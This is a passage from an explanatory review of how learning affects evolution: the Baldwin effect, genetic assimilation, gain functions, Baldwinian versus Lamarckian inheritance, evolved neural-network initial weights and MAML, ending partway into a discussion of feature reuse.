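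A fitness penalty for learning is not enough to make a learned trait inborn, however, because mutation must also be able to reach a genotype that produces the trait at birth. Mayley repeated the experiment with a different rule for turning genotypes into phenotypes. If the genotype has an even number of 1s, the phenotype is a copy of it, and if the number is odd, every bit is reversed. With four bits, for example, the genotype 1000 produces the phenotype 0111, which needs to learn just one bit to reach the goal of 1111. But the only genotype that produces 1111 at birth is 1111, which is three mutations away. The first mutation toward it gives a genotype such as 1100, whose phenotype, also 1100, has fewer 1s than 0111 and cannot reach the goal by learning.

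Under this rule, the whole population kept relying on learning, whether or not learning carried a penalty, and did not reach the goal. Mayley called the missing property neighbourhood correlation, meaning that when two phenotypes are close enough for learning to get from one to the other, their genotypes are close enough for mutation to do the same. In the 1987 model, every learned setting has an inborn equivalent one allele away, which makes assimilation unusually easy in this respect. Mayley notes that ordinary genetic algorithms are less constrained than this deliberately extreme test because their mutation and crossover can make larger changes.

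### Between learning and instinct

In the 1987 model, a connection is either completely inborn or completely open to learning. Turney's model allows intermediate degrees by separating the direction of an inductive bias from its strength. Direction is what the individual tends to conclude, and strength is how firmly it holds to that conclusion despite contrary experience.

Each individual must learn the correct answer, 0 or 1, to 32 questions. It sees one example of each question and then takes a test on all 32. Both the examples and the test answers contain random errors, with the same probability p. The genotype has 32 direction genes, each an inborn answer to one question, and 32 strength genes, each a number from 0 to 1. If an example contradicts the inborn answer, the strength is the probability that the individual gives the inborn answer anyway. A strength of 0 is pure learning, equivalent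 to a question mark in the 1987 model, and a strength of 1 is pure instinct, equivalent to a 0 or a 1 in that model.

An individual gets a fitness of 0 unless all its answers match the test. A perfect match earns (1 − p)^(−32), where p is the error rate, so a completely correct instinct has an expected fitness of 1. A correct instinct fails only when the test contains an error. Pure learning is riskier because an error in the examples can also cause failure. Its expected fitness is 0.73 with 1% errors and 0.97 with 0.1% errors, so instinct brings little advantage at the lower rate.

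Turney ran a population of 1,000 for 10,000 generations at three levels of error. In each run, the average strength of the inborn answers first fell and later rose, consistent with Baldwin's two phases. A learner does better to hold its inborn answers weakly while many are wrong and firmly once they are right. Almost all the inborn answers became correct. Over the last 1,000 generations, average strength was 0.54 with 0.1% errors, 0.71 with 0.5% and 0.79 with 1%.

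Random mutation alone would produce an average strength of 0.5, so that is the baseline for these numbers. At the lowest error level, selection had strengthened the instincts very little, although they were correct and slightly better than learning. At the highest level, assimilation was substantial but incomplete. In Turney's populations, mutation pulled the strengths back toward 0.5 as fast as selection raised them. Turney attributed Harvey's question marks to the same balance between mutation and selection, but those persist even without mutation. In Harvey's analysis, a population settles on one allele only if 2mN is below 1, where m is the mutation rate and N is the population size. In Turney's runs, 2mN was 2, so individuals continued to differ.

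A second experiment began with strong biases in random directions, averaging 0.86 in strength. Nobody passed the test until generation 559, compared with generation 5 in the first experiment. By then drift had lowered the average strength to 0.66, which allowed learning to correct enough of the wrong answers. The populations later reached nearly the same final strengths as in the first experiment.

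Turney then removed the strength genes and imposed a strength on every individual, so that only the directions could evolve. The results with 1% errors were as follows.

| Strength of bias | First generation with average fitness above 0.5 | Average fitness in the last 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.25 | 24 | 0.77 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 208 | 0.84 |
| Fixed at 0.75 | 6,443 | 0.91 |
| Free to evolve | 69 | 0.92 |
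| Raised from 0 to 1 over 5,000 generations, then held at 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

Gradually increasing the strength of the inborn biases combined the fast start of weak biases with the better final result of strong ones. At a strength of 0, the direction genes have no effect. As the strength rises, a wrong inborn answer causes more failures, so selection can correct the answers before they become binding. Imposing the increase also worked better than letting the strength evolve, because mutation could not reduce the final strength.

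Based on this, Turney recommended that machine learning begin with a weak bias and strengthen it gradually, but did not claim that this path is the best possible. The evidence is limited, because Turney reported only one run for each setting and the times to reach a fitness of 0.5 vary irregularly between error levels. Turney's task also favours a weak start more than Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 task does. A pure learner has a good chance of passing Turney's test in the first generation, whereas an individual with 20 question marks has almost no chance of finding Hinton and Nowlan's pattern.

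### Complete, partial and absent assimilation

In a constant environment, whether a learned trait becomes inborn depends on whether mutation or crossover can produce the inborn version and whether the remaining penalty for learning is large enough for selection to overcome chance. In Mayley's model, the penalty stays at 0.5 until the last bit is inborn, and assimilation is nearly complete. In the 1987 model, the penalty almost vanishes before the last question marks do, and assimilation is usually partial. This fits the broader theory that Morgan (2020) describes, in which plasticity helps good phenotypes appear sooner but slows their genetic fixation, because inheriting what one can reliably acquire brings little benefit.

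In a changing environment, selection can favour keeping some learning permanently. Le (2026), in *The forces at hand*, extended the 1987 model so that in each generation, with probability ψ, the correct setting of one randomly chosen gene is reversed. An individual with an inborn setting at that gene can then no longer succeed, while one with a question mark there simply learns the new setting. If F(q) is the expected fitness with q question marks and no wrong alleles before the change, adding one more question mark changes an individual's expected fitness by

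(ψ/L)[F(q + 1) − 1] − [1 − ψ(L − q)/L][F(q) − F(q + 1)]

The first term is the benefit of being able to adjust if that gene's correct setting changes, and the second is the disadvantage of having one more setting to guess. If ψ is 0, only the disadvantage remains, so once the wrong alleles have gone, selection never favours plasticity in a constant environment. With 20 genes and 1,000 guesses, the formula implies that a first question mark is beneficial if a change occurs in more than about 4% of generations, and a fifth only if changes occur in more than about 26%.

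Le also let individuals bias their guesses towards what successful members of the previous generation had done. This social learning passes on information without changing the genes. It reduces the fitness disadvantage of a question mark, but it can't make one advantageous in a constant environment. When the environment changed, social learning lowered the rate of change at which selection began to favour plasticity. Without it, populations lost the ability to reach the target before that point, since the model has no mutation to restore lost alleles. A population may therefore keep many question marks either because selection favours them or because they do little harm to fitness. Le distinguished these cases by measuring how fitness varied with the number of question marks in each generation, instead of only counting those left at the end.

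Learning can also contribute more as evolution proceeds. In *Relocating Nonlinearity*, Le (2026) examined genetic programming, in which selection acts on computer programs. Each program turns the inputs into a single number, and a separate learner then fits a rule that predicts the correct answer from that number. Offspring inherit the program but not the fitted rule. Le compared how well the best programs did with and without the learner across 63 combinations of problem and learner. In only four combinations, the programs came to do by themselves what learning had supplied, and three of those four used ordinary genetic programming, which has no separate learner. In 44 combinations, the contribution of learning grew over generations.

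In one problem, the correct answer depended on whether an even or odd number of four inputs were switched on. The best program's accuracy without learning fell from 0.713 to 0.394, while its accuracy with learning rose to 1.000. This can happen because a program that only counts the active inputs answers poorly by itself, but the learner can solve the problem by assigning "even" or "odd" to each count. Learning carries no fitness penalty here, so selection does not favour programs that could manage without it. It favours programs that the learner can use, and these may be less accurate before learning than their ancestors were.

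How long a learner lives also affects whether a behaviour becomes inborn. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied meta-learning, in which an outer training process shapes a network that must adapt to new tasks. The outer process produced either a learning strategy or a hard-coded behaviour, depending on how uncertain the environment was, how complex the task was and how long the learner lived. Lange and Sprekeler concluded that it makes sense to hard-code behaviours that are too complex to learn in the time available, as well as those that always work.

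## When does learning speed evolution up, slow it down or change where it ends?

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning strengthens selection among individuals whose networks do not work at birth, but weakens it late in evolution. Without learning, an individual with one wrong connection has a fitness of 1, while a fully correct individual has a fitness of 20. If the first individual can correct the connection by learning, its expected fitness rises to 19.96, so selection barely favours the better genotype. Learning weakens selection here by making good and poor genotypes perform alike, which Mayley named the hiding effect.

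### A two-genotype example

Suppose half of a population has a genotype value of 2 and the other half has a value of 4, and each individual's fitness equals its phenotype value. Without learning, the phenotype equals the genotype, so individuals born at 4 have twice as many offspring as those born at 2. They produce two-thirds of the next generation, and the average genotype value rises from 3 to 3.33.

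The table compares this with three kinds of learning. Inheritance is Baldwinian, so offspring start at 2 or 4 whatever their parents reached.

| Effect of learning | Fitness of genotype 2 | Fitness of genotype 4 | Share of offspring from genotype 4 | Average genotype after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2 | 4 | 67% | 3.33 |
| Adds 4 to both | 6 | 8 | 57% | 3.14 |
| Doubles both | 4 | 8 | 67% | 3.33 |
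| Adds 1 to genotype 2 and 8 to genotype 4 | 3 | 12 | 80% | 3.60 |

If two genotypes have fitnesses of 4 and 2, adding 4 to both slows evolution, even though the better genotype is still 2 points ahead. An individual's share of the next generation depends on the ratio of its fitness to that of others, and this ratio falls from 2 to 1.33.

### The gain function

Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, turned this observation into a general rule. If f(x) is the fitness of genotype x without learning and f_L(x) is its fitness with learning, the gain function is

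g(x) = f_L(x) / f(x)

For two equally common genotypes, x₁ and the fitter x₂, the average genotype after selection without learning is

x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) × f(x₂) / [f(x₁) + f(x₂)]

The last fraction is the share of offspring that come from x₂. Learning speeds evolution if it increases that share, which happens when

f_L(x₂) / f_L(x₁) > f(x₂) / f(x₁)

Dividing both sides by f(x₂) and multiplying by f_L(x₁) turns this into g(x₂) > g(x₁). So learning speeds evolution if the better genotype gains proportionally more from it, and slows evolution if that genotype gains less. In the table, adding 4 multiplies the fitness of genotype 2 by 3 but that of genotype 4 by only 2, so evolution slows. Doubling gives both the same proportional gain, so the speed stays the same. In the last row the gains are 1.5 and 3, so evolution speeds up.

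Paenke and colleagues extend the result to any number of individuals by induction. One can also see it directly. Since f_L(x) = g(x)f(x), the difference that learning makes to the average genotype after selection is

Cov(x, g) / E(g)

Here E is an average and Cov is a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Both weight each individual by its fitness without learning. If g rises with x throughout the population, the covariance is positive and learning speeds up evolution.

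The rule applies to directional selection, in which fitness rises steadily with x across the whole population. It is exact for one generation. After that, learners and non-learners have different genotypes, so comparing them is only approximate. The rule also cannot predict how long a population will take to cross a region of low fitness, because that depends on rare events rather than averages.

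### Applying the rule

In 1994, the biologist Daniel Papaj simulated insects adapting to a new host plant and concluded that learning slows evolution. In his model, an insect's inborn response, x, lies between 0 and 1, and 1 is best. Each learning trial closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to 1, so insects that start further from 1 improve more. Fitness is 1 − (1 − z)², where z is the average response over a lifetime.

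Without learning, an insect born at 0.75 has a fitness of 0.94 and one born at 0.25 has a fitness of 0.44. With 100 trials that each close about 6% of the gap to the optimum, their fitnesses are 0.998 and 0.984, so the first insect's advantage shrinks from more than 100% to 1.4%. Paenke and colleagues show that in this model the gain function decreases as the starting point approaches the optimum, whatever the learning rate and lifespan, so learning always slows evolution.

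Learning that adds the same amount to every phenotype speeds evolution only where the logarithm of fitness curves upwards; an upward curve in fitness itself is not enough. For example, the S-shaped fitness function f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) curves upwards below zero. If learning adds 0.25 to the phenotype, fitness rises by 0.013 for an individual born at −3 and by 0.029 for one born at −2. But the proportional gains are 27% and 24%, so selection between the two individuals weakens. In simulations with 100 individuals, this kind of learning slowed evolution throughout.

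The outcome was different when learning added e^x, which helps better genotypes more. The gain function then rises until x is 0.14 and falls after that. As this predicts, the learners pulled ahead at first, but they later slowed down and the population without learning overtook them.

In an experiment with fruit flies, learning sped evolution up in some cases and slowed it down in others. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let flies lay eggs on pineapple or orange and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on one of the two. In some populations, one fruit temporarily contained a bitter chemical, so the flies could learn beforehand to avoid it. After 23 generations, the experimenters measured the flies' preferences without the chemical.

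| Fruit favoured by selection | Initial preference for it | After 23 generations without learning | After 23 generations with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning sped up the evolution of a preference for pineapple in flies and slowed the evolution of a preference for orange. Paenke and colleagues infer that flies with an intermediate inborn preference gain most from learning. A fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely samples the right one, and a fly that already prefers the right fruit has little left to learn. Selection for pineapple started where the gain from learning rises as the inborn preference for the right fruit gets stronger, and selection for orange started where that gain falls.

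This explanation assumes that flies learn about both fruits equally well. Paenke and colleagues reproduced the direction of both effects in a simulation with a gain function of this shape, but this is weak support because they chose the shape to fit the experiment and tuned its steepness. Mery and Kawecki had also discussed other explanations.

### How much learning is best?

Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, varied the amount of learning directly. They evolved a population of 200 networks that learned to recognise the letters A to E on a 9-by-9 pixel grid. Fixed detectors at each of 49 positions responded to lines in four orientations, and learning adjusted the connections from these detectors to five output units, one for each letter. A 490-bit genotype determined which orientation at each position started with the strongest connection to each output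 unit. Fitness was the number of letters a network recognised after training, and offspring inherited the genotype but not the trained weights.

Keesing and Stork measured how many letters the networks recognised at birth after 100 generations. Training each network on about 20 examples per lifetime produced better newborns than no training. With 500 examples, every network learned all five letters, so good and poor genotypes had equal fitness. The genotypes then did not improve at all, a worse result than with no training. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* similarly notes that genetic change may not occur at all if learning imposes a small enough burden.

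The distribution of training mattered as well as its amount. In one condition, every network received 20 examples. In another, each received a random number between 0 and 40, which also averages 20. Newborn networks improved faster when the numbers varied. Keesing and Stork summarize that, compared with selection alone, the combined system did twice as well with equal training and four times as well with varied training.

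Suppose one network needs 5 examples to learn a letter and another needs 15. If both receive 20, they get the same score. If each receives a random whole number of examples from 0 to 40, the faster learner succeeds 88% of the time and the slower one 63%, so selection again favours the better start. Scoring networks during training as well as at the end would have a similar effect.

In these networks, learning within a lifetime typically raised fitness by only about 5%. A network's performance in later generations therefore depended more on how learning had affected its ancestors' reproduction than on its own training.

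### When learning changes the end point

In the examples so far, learning changed how fast a population approached a given genotype. In the foraging simulation of *How learning can change the course of evolution*, it also changed which genotype the population reached. The simulated animals search a grid for two types of food, and the more plentiful type alternates from season to season. Each animal inherits an aptitude between 0 and 1. An aptitude near either end makes it good at gathering one food and bad at gathering the other, while 0.5 makes it mediocre at both. Learners begin life with a skill equal to their aptitude, and the skill shifts towards whichever food they gather successfully. They also learn when to move and when to eat.

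Aptitude evolved faster in learners that could change only their actions than in animals that could not learn, but more slowly in learners that could also change their skill. The slowdown fits the hiding effect, since an animal that can learn the skill depends less on being born with it.

When seasons were long, the learners' inherited aptitude evolved towards the food that was plentiful at the time, which individuals also learned to gather. When seasons were short, individuals still learned to specialise in the season's food, but their inherited aptitude settled near the middle. Animals without learning started from the same intermediate aptitudes and split into two groups of specialists within about 4,000 time steps.

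To check that the inherited difference mattered for behaviour, the experimenters took the genotypes from the end of both simulations and switched off learning and reproduction. They placed the animals in an environment with equal amounts of both foods. The descendants of learners ate a more mixed diet than the descendants of non-learners.

A simple model shows why learning can favour a genotype in the middle. If α is an animal's aptitude for one food, 1 − α is its aptitude for the other. Learning can raise either skill by up to δ, but not above 1. If the two foods are equally common over the year, fitness is

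W = ½ min(1, α + δ)^q + ½ min(1, 1 − α + δ)^q − cδ

Here q determines how steeply success rises with skill, and c is the penalty for being able to learn. The values below are for q = 2 and leave out c, which is the same for every aptitude within a row.

| Range of learning, δ | Fitness at aptitude 0 or 1 | Fitness at aptitude 0.25 or 0.75 | Fitness at aptitude 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
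| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Without learning, the extreme specialists do best. With a δ of 0.5, an animal born in the middle can become fully skilled at either food, while one born at an extreme can become only half skilled at the other. Selection therefore favours starting in the middle, although no animal learns to be a generalist. If δ is above 0.5, selection favours a range of aptitudes around the middle equally.

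The study calls this outcome the "Baldwin veering effect" and describes it as independent of q. When δ is 0.5, an intermediate aptitude is an advantage whatever the value of q. But if q is below 1, generalists do best even without learning, so learning does not change the end point. The model assumes that animals adjust instantly each season, and represents slow learning only by a smaller δ. The study does not establish whether the simulated animals with intermediate aptitudes succeeded because they adapted faster or because their food supply was steadier.

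### Separating selection from inheritance

The gain function concerns Baldwinian inheritance. If offspring also inherit what their parents learned, the population can change by a second route. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, also by Frank, separates the two with an equation that George Price introduced in 1970:

Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(wΔx)

The left side is the change in the population's average inherited value. On the right, w is an individual's fitness divided by the population's average fitness, x is the value it inherited, and Δx is the difference between x and the value it passes on. The covariance is the effect of selection among starting points, and the other term is the effect of changes between what parents inherited and what they pass on.

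Under Baldwinian inheritance, learning affects w but not Δx, so without mutation the last term is zero. In the two-genotype example, learning that adds 4 to both phenotypes weakens selection, reducing the covariance from 0.33 to 0.14, so the average rises by only 0.14. Under Lamarckian inheritance, the covariance is also 0.14, but every parent passes on the 4 it gained, so the average rises by 4.14.

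According to Frank, the inherited values tend to evolve to support a better learning process when learning is not heritable, and towards a better response to the particular problem when it is. The equation only divides up a change after it has happened and cannot predict which regime will do better.

### Baldwinian and Lamarckian inheritance on the same problems

Benito and colleagues compared the regimes on two graph problems. The first is to find the largest set of points with no lines between them, and learning repairs invalid sets. The second, maximum cut, is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Learning moves one point at a time to the other group for as long as this helps. The graphs came from three random models in two sizes. They tested each program on 7,500 graphs of each type, three times per graph, and each run could score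 up to 40,000 candidates. These are the average results for the larger graphs, where higher numbers are better.

| Problem and graph model | Selection without learning | Baldwinian | Lamarckian | Specialised solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected points, Erdős–Rényi | 30.7 | 42.1 | 37.8 | 45.6 |
| Unconnected points, Barabási–Albert | 405.7 | 433.6 | 429.0 | 433.8 |
| Unconnected points, RB | 31.2 | 36.9 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
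| Maximum cut, Erdős–Rényi | 23,549 | 23,857 | 23,862 | 23,884 |
| Maximum cut, Barabási–Albert | 1,186 | 1,248 | 1,248 | 1,260 |
| Maximum cut, RB | 31,623 | 32,001 | 32,001 | 33,914 |

Baldwinian and Lamarckian inheritance both beat selection without learning on every type of graph. Baldwinian inheritance did better than Lamarckian in the search for unconnected points, but the two were practically equal on maximum cut. Baldwinian populations also stayed more varied than Lamarckian ones, because the program kept the different unrepaired strings. Variety alone doesn't explain their success, since populations without learning were also more varied than Lamarckian ones but did worse.

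The limit of 40,000 scores doesn't include the work of learning. On the large RB graphs, a search for unconnected points took about 20 seconds with Baldwinian inheritance, 3.4 seconds with Lamarckian inheritance and 2.5 seconds without learning. A Lamarckian offspring starts from a repaired string and needs little more repair, whereas a Baldwinian program must repeat much of the work in each generation.

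Benito and colleagues' theorem about strings of n bits, divided into deceptive blocks of k bits, shows how passing on what was learned can hold a population back. The program keeps one parent and produces one offspring per round. The table gives the order of growth as n increases with k fixed, leaving out constant factors. The last column assumes, pessimistically, that each learning step takes n fitness evaluations.

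| Regime | Rounds of mutation and selection | Fitness evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Selection without learning | n^(k+1) | n^(k+1) |
| Lamarckian inheritance | n^k | at most n^(k+1) |
| Baldwinian inheritance | n² | n⁴ |

Only the Baldwinian growth rates are independent of k. Suppose the unfinished block is five 0s and mutation changes one of them to a 1. Under Lamarckian inheritance, learning changes the 1 back to a 0 before the offspring reproduces, so progress requires a mutation that flips four of the five bits at once, after which learning can flip the last one. Under Baldwinian inheritance, learning affects only the score, so the offspring passes on its 1 and later mutations can add others.

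The hiding effect helps here, because selection without learning would remove each new 1. Paenke and colleagues similarly argue that, on landscapes with several peaks, a population can leave an inferior peak more easily if learning weakens selection towards it.

When k is 2, the Baldwinian and Lamarckian programs need the same order of rounds, so Baldwinian inheritance has no advantage even before counting the work of learning. Under the pessimistic count, the Lamarckian program is about as fast as selection without learning. A more efficient learning procedure could make the Lamarckian program faster than that, but it would still need at least on the order of n^k evaluations. Baldwinian inheritance would therefore be faster even then when k is 5 or more.

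### Does the type of task matter?

In *Learning and Evolution*, Pagliuca (2024) compared selection with and without learning on five kinds of task, allowing each the same total number of evaluations, including those used for learning. In the learning condition, a selected individual was mutated repeatedly, and changes that improved its score were kept. The improved individual stayed in the population, so inheritance was Lamarckian, and the results are only indirect evidence about the Baldwin effect.

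| Task | Result of adding learning |
|---|---|
| Designing a circuit that detects whether the number of 1s among five inputs is even | Clearly better and faster |
| Balancing two poles on a cart from fixed starting positions | No significant difference with exact scores; better with random errors in the scores |
| Balancing the poles after evolution with varying starting positions | Slightly better, but not significantly |
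| Minimising three mathematical functions | No significant improvement |
| Steering one robot to food, or two robots to the same food | No significant difference |

In the circuit task, the program reached a score of 0.95 after about 5 million evaluation steps with learning and 53 million without. Pagliuca attributes the difference to the many mutations that leave a circuit's score unchanged, which let learning explore widely without lowering the score. Small changes to a pole-balancing controller are more often harmful.

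Pagliuca concludes that learning helps when the task involves little or no interaction between an agent and its environment, and gives no advantage to robots that move around and change what they perceive. But learning also did not significantly help on the mathematical functions, which involve no agent at all, so the results do not divide simply between abstract and embodied tasks.

The amount of learning also differed between tasks. Pagliuca tried up to 10,000 learning steps per individual in the circuit task but only one, two or five in the robot tasks. With five steps or fewer, learning made little difference to the circuits either: average scores ranged from 0.971 to 0.981, compared with 0.974 without learning. With 100 steps or more and exact scores, every run produced a perfect circuit. More steps might not have helped the robots, since longer learning lowered performance in pole balancing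 with exact scores. But the experiments do not separate the effect of having a body from the effect of having so few learning steps.

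## What does selection put into a network's initial weights when gradient descent does the learning?

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The program calculates how the error on some examples would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The number of steps a network needs depends on its starting weights. If an outer loop selects starting weights by how well networks perform after training, those weights could come to encode a nearly finished solution, which testing the network before training would reveal. They could also come to speed up training but be useless without it.

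Midler and Vazquez reported that, on one task, their evolved networks needed less than a tenth as much training as unevolved ones, although they performed no better before training. They first posted the study in 2025, and eLife published it with its reviews in August 2026.

### The evolutionary conditioning experiments

Midler and Vazquez call their method evolutionary conditioning. The genotype is all of a network's initial weights. In each generation, the program trains every network briefly by gradient descent, scores the trained networks and picks the three best. To make offspring, it takes the weights these three had before training and adds a small random number, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to each weight. A parent's chance of reproducing depends on its lead over the third-best score, so nearly all offspring come from the top two. The experimenters fix the goal and the learning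 rule, and selection can change only the initial weights.

In the first task, the network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An attempt ends when the pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or after 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent alone and selection alone each produced networks that lasted all 1,000 steps. Evolutionary conditioning ran for 2,000 generations, with 100 practice attempts per lifetime, but the evolved networks lasted only 5.28 steps on average, which was not significantly different from the 6.88 steps for untrained networks.

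Midler and Vazquez then looked for differences that did not appear in the scores. They gave the networks 10,000 random combinations of cart position, cart speed, pole angle and pole speed, and recorded how each network pushed. The spread of the evolved network's pushes was very similar to that of the network produced by selection alone, and very different from that of an untrained network. The evolved network also pushed in the same direction as both successful networks more often than it did when the experimenters shuffled the situations. Midler and Vazquez interpret this as latent learning.

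The tiny p-values overstate the evidence because they come from drawing new situations rather than repeating the evolution. The random pole angles also ranged from −1 to 1 radian, so in about 80% of situations the pole had already tilted too far for the attempt to continue. Midler and Vazquez did not report how fast the evolved networks learned, so this experiment does not show that the networks were better learners.

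Midler and Vazquez did measure learning speed on a second task, in which a network must match items to their attributes. Given "canary" and "can", for example, it should switch on "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The population had 100 networks, each of which trained for 100 epochs (passes through the examples) per lifetime. To measure learning speed, they trained networks from every 250th generation until accuracy passed 99%. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 epochs on average, while one from generation 4,000 needed 148. Over the same generations, the error at birth stayed flat or rose.

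Evolving these weights took 40 million epochs of training (100 networks for 100 epochs in each of 4,000 generations). Starting from them saves each later learner 1,449 epochs, so about 27,600 learners would have to use them to save as many epochs as evolution took. The method may help to explain why animals learn quickly, but it is an inefficient way to train one network.

Even the final network needed more than its lifetime of 100 epochs to master the task, so the networks had probably not mastered it when the program scored them. This left differences between them for selection to act on, whereas training each network on 500 examples in Keesing and Stork's experiment did not.

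### How a worse newborn can be a better learner

A network with only two weights, v and w, shows how learning can speed up without any improvement at birth. Suppose its prediction is v × w, the target is 1, and its error is ½(vw − 1)². With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

v ← v + 0.1 × w × (1 − vw)

w ← w + 0.1 × v × (1 − vw)

| Starting weights (v, w) | Prediction at birth | Steps until the prediction reaches 0.9 |
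|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 | 0 | 42 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 15 |
| −0.5, 1 | −0.5 | 22 |

The networks that start at (0, 0.1) and (0, 1) are equally wrong at birth, but the one with the larger w learns almost three times as fast. A larger w makes v change more at each step and makes each change in v affect the prediction more. The network that starts at (−0.5, 1) is the worst of the three at birth but learns in about half as many steps as the one that starts at (0, 0.1).

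Starting at (0, 1) is also a general advantage, because the network would learn a target of −1 as quickly as a target of 1. A network that starts at (0.8, 1) is already nearly right if the target is 1, but badly wrong if it is −1. Measuring how fast a network learns only one target cannot distinguish these two kinds of advantage.

### A change in the order of learning

The items in the second task form a hierarchy that divides first into plants and animals. Animals divide into birds and fish, and each group contains individual items. The broad divisions account for more of the differences in attributes, and networks usually learn them first. Midler and Vazquez tracked this process by measuring how much activity in the hidden layer, which lies between a network's inputs and outputs, differed between categories.

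Gradient descent alone and selection alone both separated the broad categories before the narrow ones. Over the generations of evolutionary conditioning, however, all levels of the hierarchy separated at the same time. When Midler and Vazquez trained networks from different generations, those from early generations still learned the broad categories first. Those from intermediate generations separated the top two levels in a single phase. In those from late generations, the distances between categories hardly changed during training, although the networks' answers improved as much as in earlier generations.

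One of eLife's two reviewers suggested that evolution had separated the internal patterns for all items, regardless of category. Training would then only have to attach attributes to already distinct patterns, and broad categories would have no early advantage. This would explain both the faster learning and the missing sequence, but neither the reviewer nor Midler and Vazquez tested it.

### Did selection for learning cause the speed-up?

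Mutation alone might push the patterns apart. The initial weights in the item-attribute task lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so their standard deviation is about 0.06 if they are evenly spread. Over 4,000 generations, mutations with a standard deviation of 0.01 add up to a standard deviation of 0.01 × √4000, or 0.63, unless selection limits them. The weights could therefore grow about elevenfold by chance. Larger random weights could make the hidden layer respond differently to each item, speed up gradient descent as in the two-weight example, and raise the error at birth, all of which would match what Midler and Vazquez found.

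An experimenter could test this explanation by running the same program but picking parents at random. Midler and Vazquez report no such control. The other reviewer also asked how much selection contributed, but proposed a different comparison, with a Lamarckian process that trains a network briefly, adds noise and repeats.

It is also unclear how much the result would vary if the evolution were repeated. The 148-epoch figure has a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that the repeated measurements all started from the same evolved weights.

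Even if selection caused the speed-up, the experiment cannot show that selection produced a general ability to learn, because both loops used the same task. The evolved weights may be prepared for these items and attributes in a way that has no effect until training adjusts the output. The reviewer who asked for a control also suggested evolving networks on a range of tasks and then testing how they learn a specific one.

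eLife's assessment adds that it is unclear how far the models differ from earlier ones. Midler and Vazquez presented their method as new partly because they mistook Hinton and Nowlan's simulation for a Lamarckian one, as the reviewer who proposed the separated patterns pointed out. The same reviewer considered the algorithm a rediscovery of a 2020 method by Song and colleagues, and also cited *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando and colleagues, 2018), a paper on the same question not consulted here.

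### Training the starting weights by gradient descent

The method by Song and colleagues is a variant of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML also judges starting weights by how well a network performs after learning, but its outer loop uses gradient descent instead of selection, and it normally trains on many tasks:

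1. Draw several tasks from a family of related tasks.
2. For each task, begin with the shared starting weights, θ, and take one or a few gradient steps on a small set of examples.
3. Measure the error of the adapted weights on new examples from the same task.
4. Change θ to reduce the sum of these errors, discard the adapted weights, and repeat.

If L_i(θ) is the error on task i and α is the step size for learning, one gradient step produces the adapted weights

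θ′_i = θ − α∇L_i(θ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists how fast the error changes with each weight. The objective is to find the θ that minimises the total error after learning:

min over θ of Σ L_i(θ − α∇L_i(θ))

The outer loop therefore updates the starting weights by

θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σ L_i(θ′_i)

where β is its own step size. As under Baldwinian inheritance, the next round begins from unadapted starting weights. But selection has to wait for a random mutation that happens to help, whereas MAML calculates which change to the starting weights would help.

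This calculation has to allow for the effect of the start on the learning step itself. For a single weight, the chain rule gives

dL(θ′)/dθ = (1 − αL″(θ)) × L′(θ′)

where L′ and L″ are the first and second derivatives of the error. The factor in brackets describes how a change in the start alters the adapted weight. Finn and colleagues found that they could leave this factor out almost without loss. On a test of image recognition with one example per class, accuracy was 48.1% without it and 48.7% with it.

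An example with one weight and two tasks shows how MAML differs from ordinary training on both tasks. The error is ½θ² on task A and (9/2)(θ − 10)² on task B, so the best weights are 0 and 10. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, one gradient step closes 10% of the gap to the best weight in task A and 90% in task B.

| Starting weight | Total error before learning | Total error after one step on each task |
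|---|---|---|
| 9, the best start without learning | 45 | 32.9 |
| 1, the best start for one step of learning | 365 | 4.1 |

Ordinary training puts the weight near 10 because errors on task B count for more. MAML puts it near 0 because learning can quickly correct a large error on task B but not on task A. MAML's starting weight is about eight times worse than ordinary training's before learning, but about eight times better afterwards. This result resembles Lange and Sprekeler's conclusion that it makes sense to hard-code what a learner has too little time to learn.

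Finn and colleagues demonstrated the method on sine waves. Each task was a wave with a different height and horizontal shift, and the network had to learn it from a few points. Training one network on all the waves produced a poor start, because different waves require different outputs for the same input. A network with MAML's starting weights adapted to a new wave from five points. It predicted the whole wave even when all the points lay in one half of the range, so its weights contained information about the shape that all the waves share.

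The networks also learned to recognise classes of images that the outer loop had never used. In a test with five new classes, MAML reached 48.7% accuracy from one example per class and 63.1% from five. Fine-tuning an ordinarily trained network reached 28.9% and 49.8%, while guessing would give 20%. These results show that the networks were ready to learn new tasks from the same family, which Midler and Vazquez could not show with a single task.

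### Fast learning or reused features?

*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested two possible explanations of how MAML's starting weights work. The weights could be easy to change, so that a few gradient steps reorganise the whole network for a new task, or they could already detect useful features, such as shapes and textures, so that little learning is needed.

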